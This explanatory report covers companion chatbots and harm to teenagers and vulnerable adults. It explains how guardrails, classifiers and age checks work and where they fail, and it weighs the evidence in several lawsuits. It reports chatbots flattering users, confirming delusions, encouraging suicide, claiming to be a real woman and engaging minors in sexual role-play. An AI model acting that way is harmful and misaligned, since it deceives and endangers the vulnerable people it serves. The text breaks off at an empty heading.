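# Companion chatbots and harm to minors and vulnerable adults: how to judge the cases, the safety gaps and the evidence

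## Companion chatbots, their safeguards and the harms reported

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that someone builds or uses for an ongoing social, romantic or emotional relationship. Some companies sell companion apps, which are made for that purpose. Replika, on the market since 2017, gives each user a single animated friend or partner. Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, lets users write characters for one another, many of them based on fiction or celebrities. People mostly use general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, to write, study and look things up, but some also use them as companions.

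Tens of millions of people, including teenagers, use companion chatbots. Since October 2024, several families have sued Character.AI over the death or injury of a child. The company stopped under-18s from chatting with its characters in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing possible litigation costs among its reasons. People still disagree about how much these products harm teenagers and vulnerable adults, partly because they often have different products, harms and standards of proof in mind.

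### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) collected more than 130 companion apps and examined five of the most popular: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Users can choose a character's looks, gender, age and backstory, and even write its "thoughts". New Replika users start with a long survey about their desires and mental health.

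People can also get a companion without a dedicated app. Some instruct ChatGPT to take on a personality and a social role, as *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites research on people who formed a relationship with an assistant unintentionally while using it for work. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architecture, so the purpose of the relationship is what distinguishes them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses the broadest of these definitions, counting any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended.

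The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) act, usually called SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes like customer service or productivity, video-game characters that stick to the game, and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT is probably covered, since productivity is not its only use. New York's law, from earlier in 2025, is a little narrower because it also refers to a chatbot's retained history of the user and its unsolicited prompts, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out. The American consumer regulator, the FTC (2025), sent its inquiry into chatbots "acting as companions" not only to the maker of Character.AI but also to Alphabet, Instagram,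 Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The definition of "companion" needs checking in each source. A survey of "AI companion" users may or may not include teenagers who confide in ChatGPT, and the number of users it reports depends heavily on whether it does.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A companion chatbot is built on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. The model itself keeps no record of the user between messages, so each time the user sends one, the product assembles text for the model to continue.

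The package usually begins with a persona, the character the chatbot is told to play, with a name, a manner and often a life story. The company, the user or a stranger who published it for others may have written it. Stored notes about the user from earlier chats come next, and might include a pet's name or a recent breakup. The conversation so far follows, or as much of it as fits, and the new message comes last. The model generates its reply one fragment at a time, and the choice of each fragment is partly random, so the same package can produce different replies. Many products run a filter over the user's message, the reply, or both.

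A screenshot of a chat shows the latest messages but not the persona and stored memory that the model also received. Without those, an investigator can't easily tell whether an alarming reply came from the model's general habits, a character description written by a stranger, or weeks of the user's own messages. Typing the same question into a fresh account doesn't recreate the original conditions, because the new account lacks that history. Memory also shapes how the user sees the character. Replika keeps a "diary" for its character, which, as Rauh and colleagues observe, adds to the illusion that the character stays active while the app is closed.

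### Guardrails and what they miss

A guardrail is any rule, training, filter, age check or product limit that a company uses to prevent harmful behaviour. A guardrail gap is a harmful behaviour that the guardrails permit, miss or stop only some of the time. OpenAI has described ChatGPT's guardrails in some detail, so they serve as the example here, but a given companion app may not have them all.

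Safeguards can fail because a company's written rules are bad or because its chatbot doesn't follow good ones. Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" interactions with children, according to reporting that Knox and colleagues cite. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced a version of the product for ages 13 to 17, OpenAI said that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the children's media watchdog Common Sense Media published in October 2026, drew on more than 4,000 test prompts from before and after the launch. Its testers found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person, but that it continued to refuse explicit sexual role-play.

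Companies try to build their rules into a model through training. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with support, according to its post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). OpenAI also acknowledges in the post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations, which are the kind companion users have. Its example is a chatbot that correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its rules.

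Filters are separate programs, called classifiers, that score messages and block the ones they rate as dangerous. OpenAI conceded that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a message was. A filter that looks at one message at a time can also miss danger, because a request that looks innocent on its own can mean something else after the user has spent an hour expressing despair. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) argues more generally that harm in companion chats develops over many turns, and that researchers have to read the user's disclosures together with the chatbot's replies.

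OpenAI has since tried to close this gap. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and apart from its general memory of the user. In the company's internal tests of long chats about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% after the wider set of updates. The post gives no starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not delusions or dependence.

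Crisis referral means directing a user at risk to a helpline, emergency service or trusted person. ChatGPT refers users to the 988 line in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT after the teen launch, the chatbot missed more than one in four of the referrals the institute judged necessary across the mental health conditions tested. Even when a referral appears, the user has to act on it. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might report imminent threats to other people to the police after human review, but that it was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy.

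Age assurance is any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the topics a person raises, the times of day they are active and how old the account is. OpenAI says elsewhere that adults mistaken for teenagers can confirm their age with a selfie. Child-safety groups worry more about teenagers being mistaken for adults. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults, and over many days none of them switched to the teen version, even after testers told the chatbot that they were 13. A test account imitates only part of how a teenager behaves, so the system may identify real teenagers more often, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often it does.

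Most time limits are only reminders. California's law requires one at least every three hours, but only for users the operator knows are minors. A reminder doesn't change the conversation, and a crisis can begin and end in much less than three hours.

Parental controls let a parent link to a teenager's account, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. Parents can't read the chats, according to *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* (Ticong, 2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts when its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive history. OpenAI replied in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the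 controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. (Common Sense Media takes funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates.) The results could mean that alerts depend on weeks of history or that the controls weren't yet fully active. Either way, a parent who has just linked an account may have less protection than they think.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable. Combining safeguards helps most when they fail independently, but those on companion chatbots often fail together. If the system mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, for example, none of the teen rules, teen reminders or parental alerts apply. These protections also don't cover vulnerable adults.

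### Five kinds of reported harm

Under Knox and colleagues' definition, a companion chatbot harms someone if it leaves them worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely person may therefore be better off with a chatbot than with nothing and still be harmed by it, if a safer product would have left them better off.

The gravest reported harms occur when a chatbot encourages suicide or neglects a person in a suicidal crisis. Some complaints and news reports describe replies that urged a person on. Others describe a chatbot that continued the conversation when a friend would have gone for help. Encouragement and neglect require different evidence, because neglect can be recognized only by someone who knows what messages the chatbot had already received.

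Sexual interaction with minors includes flirtation and role-play as well as explicit text, whoever starts it. Knox and colleagues mention an xAI companion character that pushed sexually explicit role-play. The iPhone version of its app was reportedly rated for ages 12 and up at the time. Most people would count such an exchange with a minor as a harm in itself, whatever happened afterward.

A chatbot reinforces a delusion when its replies confirm or extend a user's false and fixed belief. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that if someone who felt invincible after two nights without sleep said they could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and subtly reinforce it by asking curious questions. Research suggests that general-purpose chatbots might amplify delusional thinking in people who are already vulnerable, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no clear evidence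 that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition.

Emotional dependence is reliance that causes distress when the chatbot is absent or crowds out other parts of life. Some Replika users report guilt about deleting or neglecting their companion, and some companions generate messages saying that the idea hurts them. Knox and colleagues quote a user who avoided the chatbot for a day, troubled by what would happen to it if the user could never log in again. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or unsafe, may contribute to both dependence and delusion.

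Displacement, in which a chatbot takes the place of friends, family or professional care, is the hardest harm to see. In a 2025 survey of American teenagers cited by Rauh and colleagues, as many as one in three had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI companion instead of a person. It is not known how many of them would otherwise have talked to anyone. Heavy use of companions was associated with more loneliness in some studies, but chatbots reduced loneliness in others.

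A single case can involve several of these problems. For example, a teenager who depends on a chatbot may also turn to it in a crisis.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The table ranks seven kinds of evidence, strongest first, by how well each can show that a chatbot caused harm. The order is different for other questions. Of the seven, an internal document is the best evidence of what a company knew, and a complete chat log is the best evidence of what a chatbot wrote to a particular person. A "simulated user" is a researcher, or a program, posing as a person of a given age and condition.

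| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Whether use changes an outcome on average, because chance decides who gets the chatbot | What happened to one person; very rare outcomes such as suicide |
| Clinical record | Symptoms, diagnoses and dates, as clinicians noted them at the time | What the chatbot wrote; whether the illness would have come anyway |
| Chat log | The exact words, their order and their timing, if the log is complete | The rest of the person's life; what they would have done without the chatbot |
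| Survey | How common a use or feeling is among those who answer | Which came first, since lonely people may be likelier to choose companions |
| Product test | What a product replies to a simulated user on a given date | How often real users get such replies, or what the replies do to them |
| Internal document | What a company knew or decided, and when | That anyone came to harm as a result |
| Complaint | What the person suing alleges, and which records to ask for | That any of it is true |

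A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains allegations, and a settlement doesn't turn them into findings. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle a case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy, along with related suits, so no trial tested her allegations. A company's admission against its own interest, like OpenAI's about long conversations, deserves more weight than an allegation, but it describes how the product can fail, not whether it failed a particular person.

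## Reading the record of a teenager's death or injury

Most of what the public knows about a young person's chats with a chatbot comes from lawsuits. The family's lawyers read thousands of messages, pick out a few dozen and build an argument around them. The company answers with other messages, or with totals. A reader can still get a good deal out of such a record by putting the same six questions to every case:

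1. Which product and which model did the young person use? Companies often change the model behind a product without changing its name, so a fault in one version may be absent from the next.
2. Which chat logs exist, and who chose the excerpts? An accurate excerpt proves that certain words appeared on the screen, but the messages around them can change what they meant.
3. What state was the person in before the chats began, and who recorded it? A doctor's note from the time is better evidence than a parent's memory or a remark typed to a chatbot.
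4. What did the guardrails do? The product might have pointed to a helpline, refused a request, ended the chat, alerted someone or done nothing.
5. What does the company answer? Some replies dispute the facts, while others accept them and dispute what they mean.
6. What has a court decided, and what have the parties settled?

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their case is the best documented of those involving minors.

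Adam paid for a ChatGPT subscription and used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI launched in May 2024, according to Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint*. The product's memory feature was on by default, and he left it on. The name GPT-4o covers more than one version of the model, however. His parents quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update that it released in late April 2025, two weeks after Adam died, and soon withdrew. The version he used may well have flattered him too, but this admission doesn't prove it.

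Raine (2025), Adam's father, told a Senate subcommittee that the family had no idea his son was suicidal. When they got into Adam's phone about a week after his death, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media, but they found his ChatGPT logs instead. Adam had talked to ChatGPT about politics, philosophy, girls and family drama, according to a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer.

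The original version of Raine and Raine's *Complaint* (2025) quoted a selection of these chats. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the "selective portions" needed more context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that the court would decide what became public.

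One passage in the complaint reads differently in context. In both versions, the parents quote ChatGPT telling Adam that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. They present this as an attempt to displace his family. The PolitiFact reporter Tuquero (2025) saw more of the exchange in transcript excerpts supplied by the family. The full reply ran to 384 words, of which the complaint quotes about 40. Adam had just written that his brother was friends only "with what I show him", so ChatGPT was agreeing with an idea he had raised and offering itself as the exception. That is still a bad reply to a lonely 16-year-old, but it looks more like sycophancy than a campaign to separate him from his brother, so an investigator would look for a different fault in the product.

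Quotations in a complaint also need checking. In the introduction to their complaint, the Raines quote a sentence from Adam's last exchange with ChatGPT and end it with a full stop, but in the longer transcript later in the document, the sentence continues with a qualification. The qualification doesn't make the reply safe, though someone who read only the introduction wouldn't know about it.

Press reports can be even less reliable on names and dates. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) used the father's name for the dead boy, and Tuquero's article gives two dates for the death, five days and one day after the same conversation. Court documents are a better source of dates for a timeline.

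The two sides describe Adam's earlier state differently. His father remembered him as extremely optimistic about his plans until the final weeks. OpenAI replied in court that Adam had told ChatGPT of "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts, going back several years before he used it (Insurance Journal, 2025). Both accounts could be sincere, since teenagers hide such thoughts from their parents. But OpenAI's evidence is what Adam typed to a chatbot in 2025 about how he had felt years earlier, which isn't a medical record. The complaint itself mentions the recent deaths of his grandmother and his dog. School and medical records from before September 2024 would help settle how unwell he already was.

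None of the guardrails ended the conversations. By Raine and Raine's count, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. A photograph he uploaded shortly before he died scored 0% for self-harm risk, although it showed his preparations.

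If these figures are right, OpenAI's safeguards failed in two ways. The system detected danger many times without stopping a conversation, and it missed the most urgent sign, the photograph. The parents stress the first failure, but if OpenAI had fixed only that one, the system would still have missed the photograph.

Just over half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, and it's unclear whether Adam wrote all 377. The parents allege that the system scored everything in real time, but outsiders can also score old messages later with OpenAI's public moderation tool. An investigator should therefore ask for the company's own dated records of each score and of what happened next.

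Another figure in the complaint is weaker evidence than it sounds. The parents write that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. But such a total would include encouragement and warnings alike, as well as any reply that named the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Even if about a hundred replies named the lifeline, more than a thousand mentions would remain, and someone would have to read them to know what ChatGPT had said.

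In its best-known answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own* (Mukesh, 2025) reports that the family's lawyers shared his account data with The Washington Post in December 2025, and that the Post counted 74 suicide warnings. The two numbers may not conflict, because OpenAI's includes advice to talk to someone he trusted. Neither number contradicts the complaint, since the parents concede in its original version that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to its answers. They object that it also supplied the dangerous information.

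The total of a hundred referrals over seven months doesn't show when they occurred. By the end, Adam and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 650 messages on some days, according to his parents. A referral on such a day may have made little impression, especially if the next reply carried on as before. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation doesn't interrupt harmful engagement. To judge the referrals, a reader would need to know how many came in the last weeks, what Adam replied, and what ChatGPT wrote next. They are evidence in OpenAI's favor that the training worked some of the time, and they also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of danger.

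OpenAI also argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death, and that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to a press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This is mainly an argument about who bears responsibility. It is a weak description of what went wrong, because OpenAI had trained its models for conversations about self-harm and so plainly expected them. The family's lawyer called the attempt to shift liability disingenuous.

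OpenAI also states in its filing that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT didn't cause the death. A chat history can't show whether ChatGPT caused the death, because it contains nothing about what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. The lawsuit is still open.

### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had used Character.AI since the previous spring and had grown attached to a character modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. She alleges that he became isolated as the attachment turned romantic and sexual, and that the company gave children access to an untested product.

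On Character.AI, the first question also covers the persona, so an investigator needs the description written for the character, as it stood when Setzer used the chatbot.

Setzer's chat logs raise a problem that Adam Raine's don't, because Character.AI lets users edit a character's replies. The company told CBS News in October 2024 that Setzer had rewritten some of them and that he, not the chatbot, had written the most sexually graphic ones. No court tested this claim. If it's true, text that a user wrote can appear in a saved chat as the chatbot's, and only the company's record of the original replies would show the difference. The claim also wouldn't explain why a 14-year-old could continue such a role-play at all.

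The company made no such claim about the exchange that Garcia's lawyers stress most, in which the character asked Setzer shortly before his death to come home to it. On its own, that's an ordinary line of romantic role-play, and a filter that checks one message at a time wouldn't flag it. According to the lawsuit, though, he had already expressed suicidal thoughts to the character. In an earlier exchange, which The New York Times published, the character told him not to talk like that. A reader who saw only one of these two exchanges would think the chatbot had either tried to protect him or encouraged him to die, depending on which one they saw.

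According to Setzer's mother, a therapist saw him several times in late 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. He had been using Character.AI for months by then, so the diagnosis can't establish what he was like beforehand. It is equally consistent with her claim that the app made him ill and with an illness that was developing anyway and drew him to the app. Earlier notes from a pediatrician or a school would be more useful for judging his condition before he used the app.

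When Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI announced that it had recently added a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line if they typed certain phrases about self-harm. The announcement describes the product at that time, so an investigator would need the settings from February, eight months earlier, to know what Setzer saw.

The company denied the allegations, according to a court document Tuquero found. It also tried to get the case dismissed, partly on free-speech grounds, but a federal judge let the case proceed in May 2025. That July, Garcia's lawyers filed a second amended complaint. In a passage quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, they alleged that the developers had deliberately given their systems human-like qualities "to obfuscate between fiction and reality". Chat logs can show that a character seemed human, but the lawyers would have needed the company's internal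 documents to prove that its makers intended the confusion.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle. They didn't publish the terms. Without a trial, the complete logs and Character.AI's records may never become public.

### Juliana Peralta and the two Texas children

Juliana Peralta, 13, of Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer, but her family did not sue until September 2025. They allege that she confided suicidal thoughts to a Character.AI character based on Hero, from the video game *Omori*. They also allege that other characters had sexually explicit conversations with her and often started them.

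The allegations about the confidences and the sexual conversations involve different characters and need separate evidence. For the confidences, the reader needs to know how the Hero character replied each time and whether it ever referred her to a person who could help. For the sexual conversations, the key fact is who wrote the first explicit message, which the company's records should show even if someone edited the chat later. Character.AI offered the family its sympathy and said it had invested heavily in safety.

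The two children in a December 2024 Texas lawsuit are alive. One is a 17-year-old autistic boy whose parents say he withdrew, lost weight and hurt himself after he began using Character.AI. The other is an 11-year-old girl whose family says she had used the app since she was nine and encountered sexualized content there. Earlier health matters less in her case than in his, because most people would object to a child seeing such content whatever the child's condition.

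The boy's case shows how a lawyer's description of a message can differ from the message itself. He complained to a chatbot that his parents had limited his phone time. The complaint states that Character.AI "informed" him that murdering his parents "was a reasonable response". According to Epstein Becker Green, the chatbot commiserated with him and mentioned news in which a "child kills parents". That's an appalling thing to write to an angry teenager, and a reasonable person could take it as a hint, but it isn't the same as telling him that murder would be reasonable. A reporter should quote the message and attribute the interpretation to the lawyers.

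Character.AI wouldn't comment on the Texas suit but said it limited what its chatbots could say to teenagers. The January 2026 agreement to settle also covered related suits in Colorado and Texas.

### Later suits against OpenAI and Google

Amaurie Lacey, 17, of Georgia, died by suicide in June 2025. His family sued OpenAI that November, alleging that ChatGPT answered his questions about a method and told him it was "here to help however I can". The central question is whether ChatGPT's guardrails blocked the questions at first and then failed, or never activated. Only the messages just before the answer can show which happened, and the two failures need different fixes. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filings in that month's lawsuits.

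In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) includes Lacey's suit. Soon afterward OpenAI wrote that the families' lawyers intended to file more cases and that it would handle them with care and transparency.

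In one of the later cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, died by suicide on April 22, 2026. His parents sued OpenAI in October. Their lawyers at the litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) say he was healthy and had no history of mental illness. They allege that ChatGPT steered him, "unprompted", toward philosophy and persuaded him that to live was to suffer and that dying would set him free. They also say the police found no family or emotional cause. Their press release gives only the family's side.

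"Unprompted" is the claim to check first because, unlike most of what the lawyers allege, it could be confirmed or refuted in an afternoon with a complete log. His father told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*). That count doesn't show who used the words first, or whether ChatGPT kept returning to them after his son had moved on.

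The evidence about his earlier state is also weaker than it sounds. Having no history of mental illness means only that nobody had recorded one. Adam Raine's father hadn't known that his son was suicidal either, and OpenAI later pointed to years of suicidal thoughts described in the chats. The Habib logs may contain something similar, or they may support the family's account that he was well until he started these conversations. If they support the family's account, his case would be harder for OpenAI to answer than Adam's, because the company couldn't point to an earlier illness.

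Habib may not have used the same model as Adam. Tech Justice Law expects his case to join the coordinated suits, which it describes as concerning the design of GPT-4o, but his conversations took place over three months, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 the previous August. OpenAI had also introduced parental controls by then, so an investigator should find out whether a parent had linked his account and whether ChatGPT treated him as a teenager.

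A suit reported in November 2026 concerns a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina who used Google's Gemini on a school computer, so every question about the case also involves the school. The school may have chosen the settings, installed filters and kept records of what she typed. Her parents may have been unable to control or see the account. Anyone examining the case should ask the school for its records early, before it deletes them, and check whether Google disputes the chats themselves in its answer or puts the responsibility on the school.

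| Young person | Chatbot | Lawsuit | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta, 13, Colorado; died November 2023 | Character.AI | September 2025 | Agreement to settle, January 2026 |
| Sewell Setzer III, 14, Florida; died February 2024 | Character.AI | October 2024 | Agreement to settle, January 2026 |
| Boy of 17 and girl of 11, Texas; both living | Character.AI | December 2024 | Agreement to settle, January 2026 |
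| Adam Raine, 16, California; died April 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | August 2025 | Open |
| Amaurie Lacey, 17, Georgia; died June 2025 | ChatGPT | November 2025 | Open; among the coordinated suits |
| Mathias Habib, 15, Lebanon; died April 2026 | ChatGPT | October 2026 | Open; lawyers expect it to join the coordinated suits |
| Girl of 13, North Carolina | Gemini, on a school computer | Reported November 2026 | Open |

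### What recurs, and what no log contains

The chats often began harmlessly, with homework, a favorite character or a question about philosophy, and the teenager then confided in the chatbot or argued with it about whether life was worth living, while the adults nearby knew little or nothing. In the cases that ended in death, the families describe a chatbot that kept talking when a person would have gotten help. Among these cases, only Adam Raine's record has a public count of referrals to help, so it's hard to say whether the other chatbots gave no warnings or gave warnings that didn't work.

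The resemblance between the complaints is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same lawyers wrote many of them. Tech Justice Law helped bring the first suits against Character.AI, the original Raine complaint, and the Lacey and Habib cases. Lawyers who have found an argument that survives a motion to dismiss will look for clients and messages that fit it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports large identical passages in the suits that eight state attorneys general, who shared the same counsel, filed separately that October. A reporter should count the same paragraph in eight complaints as one allegation.

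The cases are also a selection from a much larger number of chats. They come from families who got into a phone or an account, found something alarming and went to a lawyer. There is no lawsuit when a chatbot talks a teenager out of suicide, or when parents never get access to the chats. The records can show that a failure happened, sometimes in terrible detail, but not how often failures happen. Companies also select what they make public. OpenAI publicized the hundred referrals but not the replies that followed them.

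Even the full log of an account wouldn't include chats on other services, and OpenAI says that Adam had looked for information on at least one other AI platform. The log also can't show whether he believed what he read, or whether he ever phoned for help after a referral. It contains only his account of what the people around him did. According to OpenAI's filing, Adam told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. His father testified that the family had no idea.

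## Reading the record of an adult's death or breakdown

The same six questions apply to adults, but the one about the person's earlier state is often harder to answer. Parents, teachers and a pediatrician see most teenagers regularly, whereas an adult may live alone and confide in nobody.

### What makes an adult vulnerable

"Vulnerable" covers very different conditions. A suicidal crisis may last only hours. Psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, can go on for weeks, as can mania, a state of high energy, racing thoughts and little sleep. Cognitive decline, isolation and bereavement may last for years. Many lonely or grieving people use a chatbot without any trouble.

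The company behind the chatbot may know nothing about any of this, because it has only what the person types. A flirtatious message from a man whose memory is failing looks like one from anyone else. The company can't see medical records, and someone in a first psychotic episode has no diagnosis to record yet. Doctors can see the records but may not know what the person types. Some patients mention that they use a chatbot but don't reveal what they tell it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models.

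*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and notes that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point.

Sometimes, though, users tell the chatbot exactly what is wrong. According to her mother, Alice Carrier told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times.

### Alice Carrier and Zane Shamblin

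Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, started using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix problems with computers and game consoles. She died by suicide in 2025, aged 24. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, and The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) summarizes her account. When Alice first raised suicidal thoughts, in 2024, ChatGPT told her to contact a crisis line or emergency services. Later, the suit alleges, it wrote to her like a friend or therapist and criticized her partner. After she disclosed a suicide attempt, it suggested a crisis line again. When she replied that crisis lines didn't help, ChatGPT agreed.

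As in Adam Raine's case, the number of crisis referrals shows little by itself. If the mother's account is right, ChatGPT failed in its reply after the referral, when Alice had turned down one kind of help and it needed to suggest another.

The suit blames updates that made ChatGPT sound more human. But Alice's own messages were also becoming more personal, and chatbots tend to match a user's style. An investigator could compare the dates of the updates with the dates in her log. The mother also claims that OpenAI's safety systems never flagged the chats for human review, but only the company's records would show whether that is true.

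OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT Alice used is no longer available. That matters to current users, but it doesn't confirm or dispute what the older version wrote to her. By then, her mother's lawyers counted 18 similar suits in the coordinated proceeding in California, up from 12 in February.

Zane Shamblin, 23, had recently finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he died by suicide in July 2025. In his last hours, ChatGPT wrote that he wasn't rushing, he was "just ready", and later wrote "rest easy, king". His family sued OpenAI that November, alleging insufficient safeguards. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filings.

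It is hard to imagine earlier messages that would make these replies acceptable. The role-play line that the chatbot character wrote to Sewell Setzer could be read as ordinary romance, but ChatGPT told Shamblin to "rest easy", which people write to the dead. The rest of Shamblin's log still matters because it would show whether ChatGPT urged him to get help earlier that night and, if so, when it stopped.

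### Deaths that followed a delusion

One of the earliest reported deaths was that of a Belgian man in his thirties, which became public in March 2023. He was extremely anxious about climate change and had spent six weeks talking to Eliza, a persona on the companion app Chai. His widow gave the chat logs to the press. He reportedly came to believe that he could give up his life in exchange for AI saving the planet, and the chatbot encouraged him and told him they would live together in paradise.

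Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was making its model safer, partly by placing "helpful text" under replies on unsafe topics. That text doesn't change the reply above it. The Belgian case came more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model in many of the later lawsuits, so GPT-4o can't be the only source of the problem.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. He believed that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. ChatGPT, which he called "Bobby", assured him that his risk of being delusional was "near zero".

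ChatGPT sometimes went beyond agreeing with the suspicion Soelberg brought to it and supplied new evidence for it, some of which pointed to his mother. When he asked it to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food, it claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol, according to press accounts quoted in *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026). When his mother got angry because he had switched off a printer they shared, ChatGPT described her reaction as "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset".

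Much of the public record of these chats comes from videos Soelberg posted himself. He was showing off replies he liked, so he may have left out any that contradicted him. The evidence about his earlier state is better than in most of these cases because the police recorded it at the time. Their reports since late 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out, describe alcoholism and suicide threats and attempts. They show that he was already in serious trouble, but not that he was delusional.

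The bank acting as executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. In the Raine case, the company argued that the user had misused ChatGPT, but that argument is weaker here because Adams wasn't the user.

Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died by suicide in October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini. His father's lawsuit alleges that Gemini convinced him he was on a covert mission to free his sentient AI wife and escape federal agents. It also alleges that the conversations led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

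Both accounts could be true. A man who thinks agents are hunting his wife can mistake a disclaimer for part of her cover story, especially if the next message is from her again. It would help to know whether he first asked for the story as fiction, and whether anything he wrote later should have made clear that he no longer took it that way.

### Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, fell while hurrying to catch a train in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in March 2025, and died after three days on life support. He was on his way to New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot he had exchanged romantic messages with. It had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and had given him an address. He had been having episodes of confusion since early that year, and his family tried and failed to talk him out of the trip. Meta declined to comment on his death.

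His mistake differed from Soelberg's or Gavalas's. He believed something false because the chatbot told him it was true, which is closer to falling for a fraud than to psychosis. His confusion probably made him easier to fool, but many healthy people also fall for invented romances online.

Meta could have prevented this without knowing about his condition. A chatbot that never claims to be human and never invites anyone to visit is safer for every user. Meta's written rules reportedly didn't forbid chatbots from claiming to be human. Detecting a suicidal crisis or a delusion is much harder, because the company has to infer the user's state from the conversation.

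### What "AI psychosis" covers

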